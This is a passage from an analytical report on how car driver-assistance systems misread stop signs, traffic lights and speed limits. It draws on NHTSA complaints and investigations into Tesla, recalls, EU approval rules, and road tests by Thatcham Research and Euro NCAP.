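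Carr suggested that the cars mistook him for a construction worker with a stop sign. If so, stopping was sensible, because a worker's sign is also small, low and close to a human body. Waymo's cars carry lidar, but accurate distance measurements help little here because the shirt is where it appears to be. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) records no actual harm.

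The shirt, unlike the billboard, counts as a deliberate attack under the definition used here, because Carr wore it to make the cars stop. An older prank by Jalopnik writer Jason Torchinsky, who fooled a Mazda's sign recognition with marker pens and a misspelled sign, also counts. Neither attack required knowledge of the software.

### The cost of ignoring false signs

After the billboard incident, Jalopnik pointed out that Tesla could probably train its cars to ignore stop signs on billboards, but that they might then ignore a real sign with a billboard behind it. A single image may not be enough to distinguish a printed sign from a real one in front of a billboard. As the car moves, a real sign shifts against the billboard behind it while a printed one stays in place, so software could tell them apart by tracking the sign over time. The time available is limited, because a car travelling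 at 35 mph and braking at a moderate 3 metres per second squared needs about 41 metres to stop.

Every other check has a similar cost.

| Reason to reject a sign | Phantom it would remove | Valid sign it might also remove |
|---|---|---|
| It overlaps a billboard | Picture on the billboard | Real sign in front of a billboard |
| It seems too large or too high | Picture on the billboard | Oversized sign, or one on a rising road |
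| It is attached to a vehicle or a person | Sign carried on a truck, printed T-shirt | School-bus sign, road worker's sign |
| The map shows no junction | Billboard, restaurant sign, T-shirt | School-bus sign, road worker's sign, sign newer than the map |

A designer can soften these rules by treating each one as evidence instead of letting it reject a sign outright. A stop sign on a yellow bus with flashing red lights is more likely to be real than one on the back of a van. But the software then has to recognise the bus, the lights and the position of the sign, and an error in any of these can make it ignore a sign that protects a child.

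### Harm from false and missed stop signs

None of these phantom stop signs led to a documented collision or injury. Weedman's car and Carr's robotaxis came to a full stop, and the car in the Burger King video slowed briefly. A stop in the middle of a 35-mph road could still cause a rear-end crash, as the Li Auto billboard case showed. The L9 was travelling at just under 50 mph on an expressway, and nobody was seriously hurt, according to The Autopian's *SUV With Emergency Braking Mistakes Billboard Ad For Real Car*. The article says the model has lidar but that cheaper versions lack it. This car may not have had it, so the crash is poor evidence that lidar fails against pictures.

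No new video of a car stopping for a printed stop sign seems to have attracted attention in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent story is of a driverless car making an emergency stop for life-size pictures of film actors on the side of a bus. Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad* attributes the stop to Waymo in its headline, but acknowledges that the professor who told the story named neither the company nor the date.

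The more serious recent cases involve cars that failed to stop. In 2025 the Dawn Project, a group that campaigns against Tesla's software, drove a Model Y with FSD 13.2.9 past a stopped school bus with its stop sign out and red lights flashing. The car then hit a child-sized dummy, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Running So-Called 'Full Self-Driving' Software Splatters 'Child' In School Bus Test*. The group wants FSD banned, and Futurism, writing about its school-bus tests, could see on the car's screen that automatic steering was on but not whether FSD was. Waymo's robotaxis provide independent evidence that software can fail at this task, having repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. One did so while a pupil who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the roadway, according to a school district's letter cited in BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out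 In Atlanta*. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 and said it had already corrected the software, but CleanTechnica's *Waymo Still Has A Problem Stopping For School Buses* reported in March 2026 that the failures had continued.

A Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man. Tesla's own data confirm that driver assistance was on, according to *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026). This does not establish that the cameras misread the sign, because Tesla's automatic steering stops for signs only if the owner has also switched on Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control. Without that feature, the car would have driven through even if it had detected the sign correctly.

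## Complaints, recalls and official investigations: what the counts say about rates and harm

The most detailed public counts for estimating how often driver assistance misreads the road come from NHTSA. American drivers can report suspected defects to the agency, and a 2021 standing order requires manufacturers to report certain crashes in which driver assistance was on. When enough reports accumulate, NHTSA may open a preliminary evaluation, which it can then close or upgrade to an engineering analysis. That analysis may lead to a recall.

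The two inquiries most relevant to misread signs, lights and markings are both into Tesla. One covers cars that braked for no apparent reason, and the other cars that broke traffic rules while using FSD.

| | Unexpected braking | Traffic violations with FSD |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 16 February 2022 | 7 October 2025 |
| Vehicles covered | 695,000 (Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–2022) | About 2.88 million (all Teslas equipped with FSD) |
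| Complaints to NHTSA | 1,182 | 44 at opening, 62 by December 2025 |
| Crashes | 0 | 14 at opening |
| People injured | 0 | 23 at opening |
| Status in late 2026 | Closed on 29 June 2026 without a recall | Apparently still open |

### Unexpected braking

NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), which opened the braking inquiry, covered an estimated 416,000 cars and 354 complaints from the previous nine months. Owners said their cars had braked at highway speed without warning, often several times in one drive. Eleven weeks later, NHTSA (2022) told Tesla in a letter that it had 758 reports. Complaints had risen from about nine a week to about 37, although Tesla had released two software updates in the meantime to reduce the problem.

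Complaint counts partly reflect publicity, so the cars had probably not become four times worse. NHTSA's closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), notes that complaints coincided with a recall, news coverage and the opening of the inquiry itself. Reported incidents later fell from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Fading publicity may explain some of that decline, but the software updates probably helped too.

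When NHTSA closed its investigation into unexpected braking in Tesla vehicles, it also had 25,731 reports that Tesla had received, bringing the total to 25,900 without duplicates. It had found no crashes. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency closed the case because the demonstrated hazard to drivers was low. NHTSA added that closing the inquiry did not mean it had found the cars free of safety defects.

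It is hard to tell how many of these events began with a misread sign or light. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024) lists Tesla's traffic-light and stop-sign function among the systems under investigation. NHTSA also asked Tesla what target the car had detected in each event, which would separate phantom signs from phantom obstacles, but it published no breakdown by target when it closed the case. The letter mentions 148 video clips judged to show false-positive slowdowns, but not how many clips the reviewers watched, so we can't calculate what percentage showed them.

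In the typical complaint, a car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds on a fast road, in sunshine, with shadows on the road surface. This suggests a cause other than a misread sign, because a car that detected a phantom stop sign would come to a complete stop if the driver did nothing, and these cars did not. Not Tesla App's *NHTSA is asking Tesla for more information after 'phantom braking' complaints* reports that the braking was more frequent at underpasses and that the software could mistake a shadow for the side of a truck. NHTSA also found that some of Tesla's data was consistent with the company's change in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Radar cannot read signs, so removing it should mainly affect the detection of vehicles and obstacles.

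Misread speed limits could still account for some cases, because neighbouring limits often differ by 10 or 20 mph. Map errors could also account for some. Most of the 25,900 reports probably have nothing to do with signs, lights or markings, but the public documents do not contain enough information to estimate the share.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

The FSD inquiry is more relevant to this report. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) began with 58 incidents, 44 from owners' complaints and 14 from manufacturers' crash reports and the media. NHTSA grouped the incidents by what the car did, and some appear in more than one group.

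| What the car did | Complaints | Crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to respond properly to a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entered opposing lanes or tried to enter a road the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Any of these could start with the car failing to detect a red light, wrong-way sign or lane arrow. Some owners alleged that the car's screen showed the wrong signal state, which would be direct evidence of a misreading. NHTSA did not count those complaints separately.

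Other cases look less like misreadings. Some cars apparently came to a complete stop at a red light and then drove into the junction while it was still red. The software most likely responded to the red light at first. It may then have mistaken another lane's green light for its own (a relevance error), or it may have read the signal correctly throughout and chosen the wrong manoeuvre (a planning error).

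Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem there. The repetition suggests that something about the intersection, perhaps its signal layout or a map error, caused the cars to fail. A national average would hide such a spot, because a car could handle almost every junction in the country correctly and still be dangerous at one of them every day.

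To find the causes, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla for a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla had to state how the software classified each relevant signal, sign and marking, whether that classification was correct, whether it conflicted with the map, and what manoeuvre the software planned. These details distinguish a misreading, such as classifying a red light as green, from a planning error, such as classifying the light correctly but planning to go anyway.

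Tesla asked NHTSA for more time to respond. According to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), the company had searched its files for words that might describe a traffic violation and still had 8,313 records to check by hand, many of them unrelated. It expected to prepare detailed answers for ten incidents a week. NHTSA moved the deadline from 19 January to 23 February 2026, and Tesla said it would probably need a second extension.

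Electrek described the inquiry as still running in March 2026. UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* mentioned it again that October but reported no result. Tesla's answers may never be fully public. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn about such crashes from redacted federal records.

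NHTSA is separately investigating whether FSD can detect poor visibility and respond appropriately. It opened the inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes and has since upgraded it to an engineering analysis. By March 2026 the inquiry covered nine incidents, including one in which a pedestrian died, according to Electrek. These crashes concern perception, but they do not belong in a count of misread signals.

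### Recalls

A manufacturer has to describe the defect in a recall, but the description often covers only what the car did and not the cause. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars with the beta version of FSD because they could drive straight on from a turn-only lane, enter a junction on a steady yellow light without due caution, or respond inadequately to a change in the posted speed limit. This recall directly concerned the response to signs and signals, but it doesn't show that the cars misread them, because a car can read a speed limit correctly and still respond badly to it.

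In January 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars that could roll slowly through some stop signs without stopping. The company had designed this as a feature, which it then disabled. To a bystander, the car would have seemed to miss the sign, but the software had detected it and was working as designed.

Phantom braking has also led to a recall of nearly 12,000 Teslas, according to Fox Business' *Over 750 Tesla drivers report phantom braking when using driving automation systems*. Tesla traced that problem to a communication error inside the car's computer, so it was not a misreading either. The size of a recall doesn't show how often an error occurs, because a recall covers the cars that have the software, whether or not they ever made the mistake.

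### From complaints to a rate

The braking inquiry has the largest counts. Its simplest rate is 25,900 reports divided by 695,000 cars, or about 37 reports per 1,000 cars. NHTSA also lists 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers but doesn't explain which reports they cover. If the numbers cover every report, only about five cars in 1,000 were the subject of any report, and those cars averaged about seven reports each.

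A rate per mile is more useful, because a car that drives further has more chances to err. It can be written as

r = C / (N · m · t · a · q),

where C is the number of reports, N the number of cars, m the miles each car drives in a year, t the number of years, a the share of those miles driven with assistance on, and q the share of events that somebody reports.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
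| Reports (C) | 25,900 | Official |
| Cars (N) | 695,000 | Official |
| Miles per car per year (m) | 12,000 | Assumed |
| Years on the road (t) | 4 | Assumed |
| Share of miles with assistance on (a) | 25% | Assumed |
| Share of events reported (q) | 100%, 10% or 1% | Assumed |

The cars would have driven about 8.3 billion miles with assistance on. If owners reported every event, the rate would be 3.1 events per million of those miles.

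| Share of events reported | Events per million assisted miles | Assisted miles per event | Time between events for one driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.1 | 322,000 | 107 years |
| 10% | 31 | 32,000 | 11 years |
| 1% | 310 | 3,200 | 1 year |

The last column assumes 3,000 assisted miles a year. The estimates range from an event most drivers will never experience to one they can expect every year, and the official figures are not enough to narrow that range. The other assumptions matter less, since doubling the share of assisted miles would only halve the rate. All three rows are averages over four years in which reports fell sharply, so they are probably too low for early 2022 and too high for current software.

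The first row is close to a lower bound if the reports are genuine and the mileage is about right, because owners do not report every event and may combine several in one report. For example, VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11479245* reproduces a single complaint about repeated sudden slowing on a drive from San Diego to Tucson and back.

The braking inquiry also gives a rare measure of how much the regulator's own count can miss. NHTSA had directly received only 1,182 of the 25,900 known reports, so its count was too low by a factor of 22, or a factor of three if the right comparison is with the 3,547 cars. Applied to the 62 complaints in the FSD inquiry, these factors would imply about 190 to 1,400 reports. That range is only an illustration, because people are probably more willing to write to a regulator about a red light than about a brief slowdown.

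There is not yet a sensible denominator for calculating a rate of FSD incidents. Dividing the 58 incidents by 2.88 million cars gives two per 100,000 cars, but the 2.88 million includes any car that has ever had FSD, even for a free trial. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the number of miles driven with FSD engaged.

Rates per car can also mislead when the cars are used differently. In October 2026 NHTSA began assessing a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents for about 1,000 vehicles, a rate per car 200 times the FSD figure. But a robotaxi may be on city streets for much of the day, and three of the four incidents came from social media videos. The petition also does not establish that the software misread a sign. The software could have missed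 the sign, failed to recognise that the school zone was active, or deliberately exceeded the limit, as UA.News reports some of the robotaxis did in videos from Austin in June 2025.

Calculating an error rate per sign would also require knowing how many signs and lights the cars passed and how many of the events were due to a misreading. Complaints cannot supply these numbers, because drivers don't write to NHTSA about signs that the car read correctly. With invented values of one sign or light per assisted mile and 1% of events due to a misreading, the table's range for the braking inquiry would become 0.03 to 3 errors per million signs and lights. The 1% could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

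### Braking for nothing and driving through red

Crashes were much more common in owners' complaints about traffic violations by FSD than in their complaints about unexpected braking. Three of the 44 FSD complaints involved a crash (7%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 19%), although these include wrong-lane cases as well as red lights. None of the 1,182 braking complaints did, which is compatible with a true share of up to about 0.3%. The difference is larger across all the reports in the two inquiries, with 14 crashes in 58 reports of traffic violations and none in 25,900 reports of unexpected braking, but that comparison is unfair because many of the FSD reports came from a system that collects only crashes.

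Simple physics explains much of it. Suppose that a car suddenly loses speed Δv, and that the driver behind reacts after a delay τ and then brakes just as hard. The gap between the cars shrinks by

Δv · τ.

A loss of 15 mph (6.7 metres per second) with a delay of 1.5 seconds shortens the gap to the car behind by about 10 metres. A driver following two seconds behind at 70 mph has a gap of 63 metres, far more than needed. Even a tailgater half a second behind, with about 16 metres, would just avoid a collision. The Tesla driver can also end the slowdown by pressing the accelerator, as most of the complainants did.

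The margin disappears when the car stops completely. On the same assumptions, a car that stops from 35 mph for a phantom stop sign uses up 23 metres of the gap, and a driver one second behind has only 16. The absence of crashes in the braking inquiry is therefore reassuring about brief slowdowns on highways, but less so about phantom stop signs. It also doesn't mean that nobody was ever hit, because the police may blame a rear-end collision on the driver behind, who has no way of knowing that the car in front braked for a shadow.

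A car that runs a red light may have no safety margin, because drivers on the other road have a green light and no reason to slow down. A car that pulls away from a standstill can be in their path within two or three seconds, and the supervising driver has to notice the movement and brake in that time. Some owners said that FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do, and NHTSA is examining whether an attentive driver could have intervened. All six red-light crash reports involved a collision with other vehicles in the junction, and four of those collisions caused injuries.

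The crash counts may also be too low. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) opened an audit of Tesla's reporting after the agency found many crashes that the company had reported at least several months late. NHTSA had recorded no deaths when it opened the FSD inquiry, but fatal crashes with driver assistance on have since been reported, including the Buena Vista crash described by Lambert and three described by Hill and Parkinson. In these crashes too, the system being on does not prove a misreading.

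## Road tests of speed-limit recognition and the European accuracy rule

Unlike complaints, a road test can give an error rate, because the tester knows the true speed limit along the whole route and counts correct readings as well as wrong ones. Speed limits suit this method because the car shows its reading on the dashboard. European law also sets a minimum accuracy for these readings.

### The approval test

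The minimum comes from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which has applied since July 2022. On a test drive, an Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) system must determine the correct limit for at least 90% of the total distance. It must also reach 80% on urban roads, on non-urban roads and on motorways and similar roads, each taken separately. This is distance-based accuracy:

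A_D = d_correct / d_total.

The drive is 400 km long and returns to its starting point. Each of the three road types must make up at least a quarter of it, and at least 15% must be driven in darkness. The laboratory and the manufacturer can agree to stop early, after more than 300 km, if the running score has varied by no more than 5% either way over the last 50 km. A car can show the wrong limit for 40 km of the full route and still pass.

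A separate test covers individual signs. The laboratory puts up at least three different numerical signs that are missing from the car's map, and the car must display each limit no later than 2.0 seconds after passing the sign. At 100 km/h, the car travels 56 metres in that time. The camera must have only one sign in view at a time, so this test excludes the clutter of a real junction. The 400-km drive includes such clutter, but the tester only checks that the display changes at a "reasonable distance" from the sign.

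Both requirements assume good signs and good visibility. The signs must have the standard design and position, with no significant damage, such as fading, bending or vandalism, and no leaves, snow or dirt covering any part of them. The camera must have a clear view for at least one second, without blinding sunlight, fog, heavy rain or snow. Read literally, the formula leaves out any stretch where the only sign for the limit fails these conditions. The 90% is therefore a minimum for favourable conditions, and accuracy in everyday driving could be lower.

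Since the regulation excludes vandalism, approval provides no evidence about how a system reads a sign that an attacker has visibly altered. A small sticker is a borderline case, because the regulation excludes only damage that "materially affects" the sign's visual properties, and a sticker that makes a camera system misread the sign may hardly change how it looks to a person.

The formula is also lenient about limits that depend on circumstances. If a country lowers its motorway limit in the rain, a system that cannot account for the weather may show the more common dry-weather limit, and the test counts that as correct.

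The laboratory, the approval authority and the manufacturer agree on the route beforehand. They must choose it so that the car passes or fails on its technical performance and not because of "an extreme route choice". This protects manufacturers from a route made up of unusually confusing junctions, but permitted routes can still produce different results. Suppose a system is correct for 99% of the distance on motorways and 85% on all other roads (invented figures). It scores 88.5% and fails if motorways make up a quarter of the route, but scores 92% and passes if they make up half. Both routes meet the rules on road types, and neither looks extreme.

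### Thatcham Research's test

In June 2026 Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation that works for insurers, published a road test of the ISA systems in an MG ZS, a Tesla Model Y and a BMW i5. Its team spent more than three weeks driving the cars a little over 4,500 miles (about 7,200 km) on many kinds of road, according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*.

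Thatcham calculated distance-based accuracy much as the EU does. It also calculated event-based accuracy, the share of speed-limit changes after which the car displayed the correct new limit:

A_E = E_correct / E_total.

It disregarded delays of up to two seconds, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*.

| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by event |
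|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

All three cars scored above 90% by distance, but the MG failed at about one speed-limit change in four and the BMW at about one in ten. These failures include changes the car missed and changes where it displayed the wrong number. Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, told Auto Express that the minimum should probably be 90% by event. Only the BMW would have met that minimum, by a narrow margin.

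When the Tesla was wrong, it was usually off by 10 mph, Al-Ani said, while the BMW's errors were much larger. Neither measure takes the size of an error into account, so showing 60 mph in a 50 zone counts the same as showing 60 in a 20 zone. The Tesla did worse in the countryside, where its map data were poorer, and had trouble with LED signs.

All three cars also displayed limits that do not legally exist in the United Kingdom, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph several times each. Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, reports Thatcham's warning that such readings can cause harsh braking or acceleration if the system is linked to cruise control. Al-Ani proposes that cars filter out any number that is not a recognised limit in the country. This should be easy to implement, since the software needs only a short list of valid numbers.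 But it would not catch a 30 sign that the car reads as 50, or a fake sign showing a legal limit.

### How both figures can be right

A car can fail at a quarter of the changes and still be correct for 91% of the distance if most of its errors are short. Let s be the average distance between speed-limit changes. If every wrong stretch begins with a failed change, the average length of an error is

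L = s · (1 − A_D) / (1 − A_E).

For the MG, this is s · 8.7 / 25.7, or about a third of the distance between changes. Thatcham's published results do not include s, so it has to be assumed. If there were 100 changes over 400 km, s would be 4 km, and the MG would make 25.7 errors totalling 34.8 km, or about 1.35 km each.

| Car | Error as a share of the spacing | Length if limits change every 1 km | Length if limits change every 4 km |
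|---|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 34% | 340 m | 1,350 m |
| Tesla Model Y | About 11% | 115 m | 460 m |
| BMW i5 | 17% | 165 m | 660 m |

A car travelling at 80 km/h covers 1,350 metres in about a minute. The BMW made fewer errors than the Tesla, but on these figures each of its errors lasted longer.

An error can end before the next change of limit because the car may recognise the new limit late, or the map may correct the camera. British roads also have repeater signs, small reminders of the current limit, so a car that misses the first sign can recover at the next repeater. This shortens the distance driven with the wrong limit, but the event still counts as a failure. Auto.cz's *Auta chybují ve čtení rychlostních limitů až v čtvrtině případů* remarks that repeaters should make the task easier than it is in the Czech Republic. Errors may also be more common where limits change every few hundred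 metres, in which case even an error that lasts until the next change is short.

Scoring only by distance or only by event can be badly misleading. A system might read every sign correctly but always update the display four seconds late. At 50 km/h, the car travels 56 metres during each delay, so 100 changes add up to 5.6 km, or 1.4% of a 400-km route. That system scores 98.6% by distance, but 0% by event if the tester allows only two seconds. Another system might get 99 of 100 changes right but miss the start of a 40-km stretch. It scores 99% by event and 90% by distance, and the dashboard shows its driver the wrong limit for perhaps half an hour.

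Thatcham argues that regulators should add the event-based measure because it covers the moments when drivers need the information. This is a good argument when the system is used to warn drivers, since a driver who has just entered a village needs the new limit immediately. The distance-based measure is more useful for judging how far a car would travel at the wrong speed if its cruise control followed the reading, so a regulator could require both.

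Event-based accuracy also depends on what counts as an event. Thatcham checked the display whenever the real limit changed, so a phantom 30 in the middle of a long 60-mph stretch would not count as an event, though it would reduce distance-based accuracy. If some of the MG's wrong distance came from phantom limits, the average error after a real change was shorter than the table suggests.

### How far the Thatcham results reach

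The published accounts omit the number of speed-limit changes the cars met, which the margins of error depend on. If limits changed every 4 km and each car drove a third of the distance, each met about 600 changes. The 95% margins of error would then be about ±3.5 percentage points for the MG and ±2.4 for the BMW. The MG would clearly be worse, but the BMW's true figure could be above or below Al-Ani's proposed 90%. With only 100 changes per car, the margins would grow to about ±9 and ±6 points. They would be wider still if the cars passed the same signs repeatedly, since a car that misreads a sign once will often misread it again.

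The test also covered only three cars, whose systems Thatcham says represent 10% of those in new cars. Thatcham chose the cars and the measure, and it will use the results in a risk rating that it provides to insurers. The numbers may still be right, but outside researchers cannot check them without the list of events.

The test also took place on British roads, while the EU rule requires correct limits on public roads in the European Union. The MG's 91.3% therefore does not show whether it would pass the approval test. Press reports describe ISA as mandatory in the United Kingdom, but The Car Expert's *What is Intelligent Speed Assist and can you turn it off?* says almost every new car there has it because of European regulations and because most manufacturers build to much the same specification for both markets. A system designed mainly for continental roads might do worse with British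 signs and maps.

Whether a system passes a single approval drive depends partly on luck. If a system had the MG's averages on the 400-km route above, and its errors occurred at random with exponentially distributed lengths, the wrong distance would average 34.8 km, with a standard deviation of about 9 km between routes. It would exceed the permitted 40 km on roughly three routes in ten. A slightly worse system, correct for 88% of the distance on average, would sometimes pass. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which awards safety ratings to new cars, acknowledges in its protocol for trucks that its speed-limit test is not intended to provide statistically significant evidence.

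### Longer routes and stricter counting

Until 2025 Euro NCAP tested speed-limit displays on a route of about 100 km. It rated the speed assistance in the 2024 MG ZS and BMW 5 Series as "adequate", according to Autocar. Euro NCAP says the hybrid MG combines its camera with map data, so if Thatcham drove that version, the result does not reflect the camera alone.

The new test is much longer. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) requires at least 2,000 km on public roads in three to five countries. Lidar, radar and cameras on the car establish the true limit, and the route should yield thousands of test points, according to Euro NCAP's *On-road driving*. That is enough to measure a typical car's error rate to within a few percentage points.

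| | EU approval test | Euro NCAP from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 400 km, or over 300 km by agreement | At least 2,000 km |
| Countries | No minimum number | 3 to 5 |
| Motorways | At least 25% | At least 60% |
| Darkness | At least 15% | At least 10% |
| Who sets the route | Laboratory, authority and manufacturer | Euro NCAP |
| Accuracy measured by | Distance | Distance and event |
| Limits that depend on rain or time | Most common condition is enough | Limit in force at that place and time |

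Euro NCAP counts an event whenever the real limit or the displayed limit changes, so phantom limits count against the car. Suppose a car meets 100 real changes and gets 90 right. It also shows ten phantom limits, each of which appears and later disappears. These add 20 display changes that match no real change, so the score falls from 90% to 75% (90 out of 120). This is the better definition for studying natural misreadings because it includes display changes caused by billboards, stickers and side-road signs.

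The protocol, too, has a loophole. Its event-based score includes only the types of limit that the manufacturer claims its system can handle. A manufacturer could avoid failed events by not claiming, say, limits that apply only in rain, though it would give up other points. The distance-based score covers all limits.

To earn its points, a car must be correct for more than 80% of the distance. The protocol gives the event threshold as "> 80 -10%", which is hard to interpret. What Car?'s *2026 car safety update* mentions a threshold of 80% with a tolerance of 10%, so a car may need to be correct for only about 70% of events. If so, even the MG's 74.3% would have been enough, but Al-Ani's result would have fallen well short.

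What Car? also rode along on a 35-mile demonstration with five cars. The Volvo EX90 identified 76% of the speed-limit changes and showed the correct limit for 80% of the distance. Its overall score of 78% is the average of the two. If the other cars were scored the same way, the missing figures for two of them can be calculated from their overall scores.

| Car | Correct by event | Correct by distance | Overall |
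|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo EX90 | 76% | 80% | 78% |
| Kia EV3 | 87% | About 97% (calculated) | 92% |
| Mazda CX-80 | About 76% (calculated) | 98% | 87% |

The Volvo and the Mazda failed at about the same share of speed-limit changes, but the Volvo showed a wrong limit for about ten times as much of the distance. The drive was so short that a single long error could account for most of that difference, and Euro NCAP told the magazine that the data did not represent the cars' real performance. The demonstration is useful mainly as a second example, from a different tester, of how much the two measures can differ.

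Of the 20 points that Euro NCAP gives for speed assistance, only 4 are for accuracy, while up to 8 are for cruise control that adopts the recognised limit. The manufacturer may decide whether the driver has to confirm the new speed. If the new setting is higher than the current speed, the cruise control must start to accelerate when traffic allows. Manufacturers thus have a stronger incentive to connect the reading to the car's speed than to improve the reading. A false reading of 100 mph may make the car speed up unless the driver has to confirm the new speed first.

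A Belgian road-safety group tested Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which controls the car's speed. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) reports that the system frequently exceeded speed limits. Speeding alone does not establish that the car misread a sign, although the headline attributes it to misreading.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, is preparing a much narrower test. Its draft *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (June 2026) describes a straight, flat, closed track in daylight and good weather, with standard signs about 5 feet above the ground. If the car is driving towards the sun, the sun must be at least 15 degrees above the horizon. To test the display, testers drive the car past one sign and then, at least 500 feet further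 on, past another with a lower limit. They repeat this three times. IIHS will decide how to rate the results after a first round of tests.

Such a test can identify a system that cannot read a clean sign, but it gives little information about how often a competent system fails. If a car reads all six signs correctly, the result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 39% (a one-sided 95% limit, assuming independent readings). The track also lacks the low sun, dirty signs and nearby exits that cause natural misreadings. The draft aims instead to promote effective warnings that drivers will accept.

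### What drivers report

Surveys of drivers are a poor substitute for road tests, but they show whether people notice errors. The Austrian automobile club ÖAMTC asked 190 frequent and 38 infrequent drivers about their assistance systems. According to VOL.AT's *ÖAMTC Analysis*, 65% of the frequent drivers and 45% of the infrequent ones had experienced malfunctions. The figure for infrequent drivers has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way because the group was so small. Three-quarters of respondents nevertheless considered the systems trustworthy, and more than 60% said one had prevented an accident. ISA was among the less popular systems.

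These answers cover every kind of assistance, from emergency braking to lane keeping, and "malfunction" can mean one false chime a year or one every day, so they cannot be compared with Thatcham's 74.3%. Another survey, reported in autotrade.ie's *Survey reveals majority of drivers recognise life-saving benefits of ADAS*, found that 23% of respondents considered some assistance features distracting, irritating or intrusive. That survey has the same limitation.

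Drivers also notice some errors more than others. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h in a 50 zone. If the system reads the limit as 30, EU rules require a flashing symbol, followed after about three seconds by a sound or a push from the accelerator pedal. If it reads the limit as 70, it gives no warning, even if the car drifts up to 65, so the driver may never notice the error. Complaints about ISA are therefore mostly about limits that are too low, although limits that are too high may do more harm.

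### How often drivers switch it off

EU rules let drivers switch ISA off, but it must come back on each time they start the car. Manufacturers have made it easy to switch off again. In a Ford, Kia or BMW, the driver holds down a button on the steering wheel, according to Auto.cz, and Mercedes-Benz and Toyota provide an icon on the screen. Al-Ani told Auto Express that inaccuracy is "exactly why" people turn the system off. He is well placed to judge, but the report gives no figure for how many do, and people may also switch off an accurate system because they want to speed.

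Official data on this should exist. Article 4 of the EU regulation obliges manufacturers to report the share of driving time or distance with ISA switched on, and how long drivers leave it on before switching it off. They must report the on and off shares separately for sound warnings, vibrating pedals, pedals that push back and automatic speed control, so the data could show which method drivers tolerate best. Approval authorities had to combine the figures and send them to the Commission on 7 July 2024 and at least every six months for two years after that, which makes at least five sets of data by July 2026. Article 4 does not require anyone to publish them.

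Manufacturers must also report how much driving is done above the limit that the system has recognised. That figure would be hard to interpret, because a driver who does 50 where the car displays 30 may be speeding or may be obeying a real limit of 50 that the car has misread. To distinguish the two, the Commission would need the true limit at each place, which the regulation does not require manufacturers to report.

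## Why speed signs are misread: side roads, exit lanes, stickers on vehicles and electronic signs

A road test shows how often a car displays the wrong speed limit but rarely why. Thatcham's percentages, for example, combine missed signs, exit-lane signs and map errors. The evidence on causes comes from owner's manuals, trials that road authorities and operators ran mostly in 2018, and technical studies of particular kinds of sign.

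It is easy to read too much into the manuals. When Kia lists a condition that can disrupt its speed-limit assistant, it admits that the failure can occur but doesn't say how often. A manufacturer also has a legal motive to list every condition it can think of. The absence of a condition from a manual means little too. Kia's manual for markets outside the United States warns of bent signs and signs high above the road, and the American edition doesn't, though bent signs are presumably no easier to read in the United States. The most useful entries, including one about exit lanes, are oddly specific and probably reflect something the engineers know about the design.

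### Exit lanes and side roads

Between March and August 2018, the toll-road operator Transurban drove ten current cars from nine manufacturers over 7,110 km of Sydney's motorways. Transurban's *NSW partially automated vehicle trials* (2018) reports that cars took speed signs on exit ramps, on parallel roads and in bus lanes as the motorway's limit. They made the same mistake with advisory signs ahead of exits. Transurban's *Queensland connected and automated vehicle trials* (2019) reports similar errors by seven cars in more than 5,500 km of driving around Brisbane later in 2018.

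The Sydney observers made 4,125 observations, but they were looking for interesting behaviour, not counting every sign, so the total cannot be used to calculate an error rate. Transurban calls its figures indicative only. It also noticed that some cars could now tell an exit's signs from the motorway's, an improvement since its first trial, in Melbourne in 2017.

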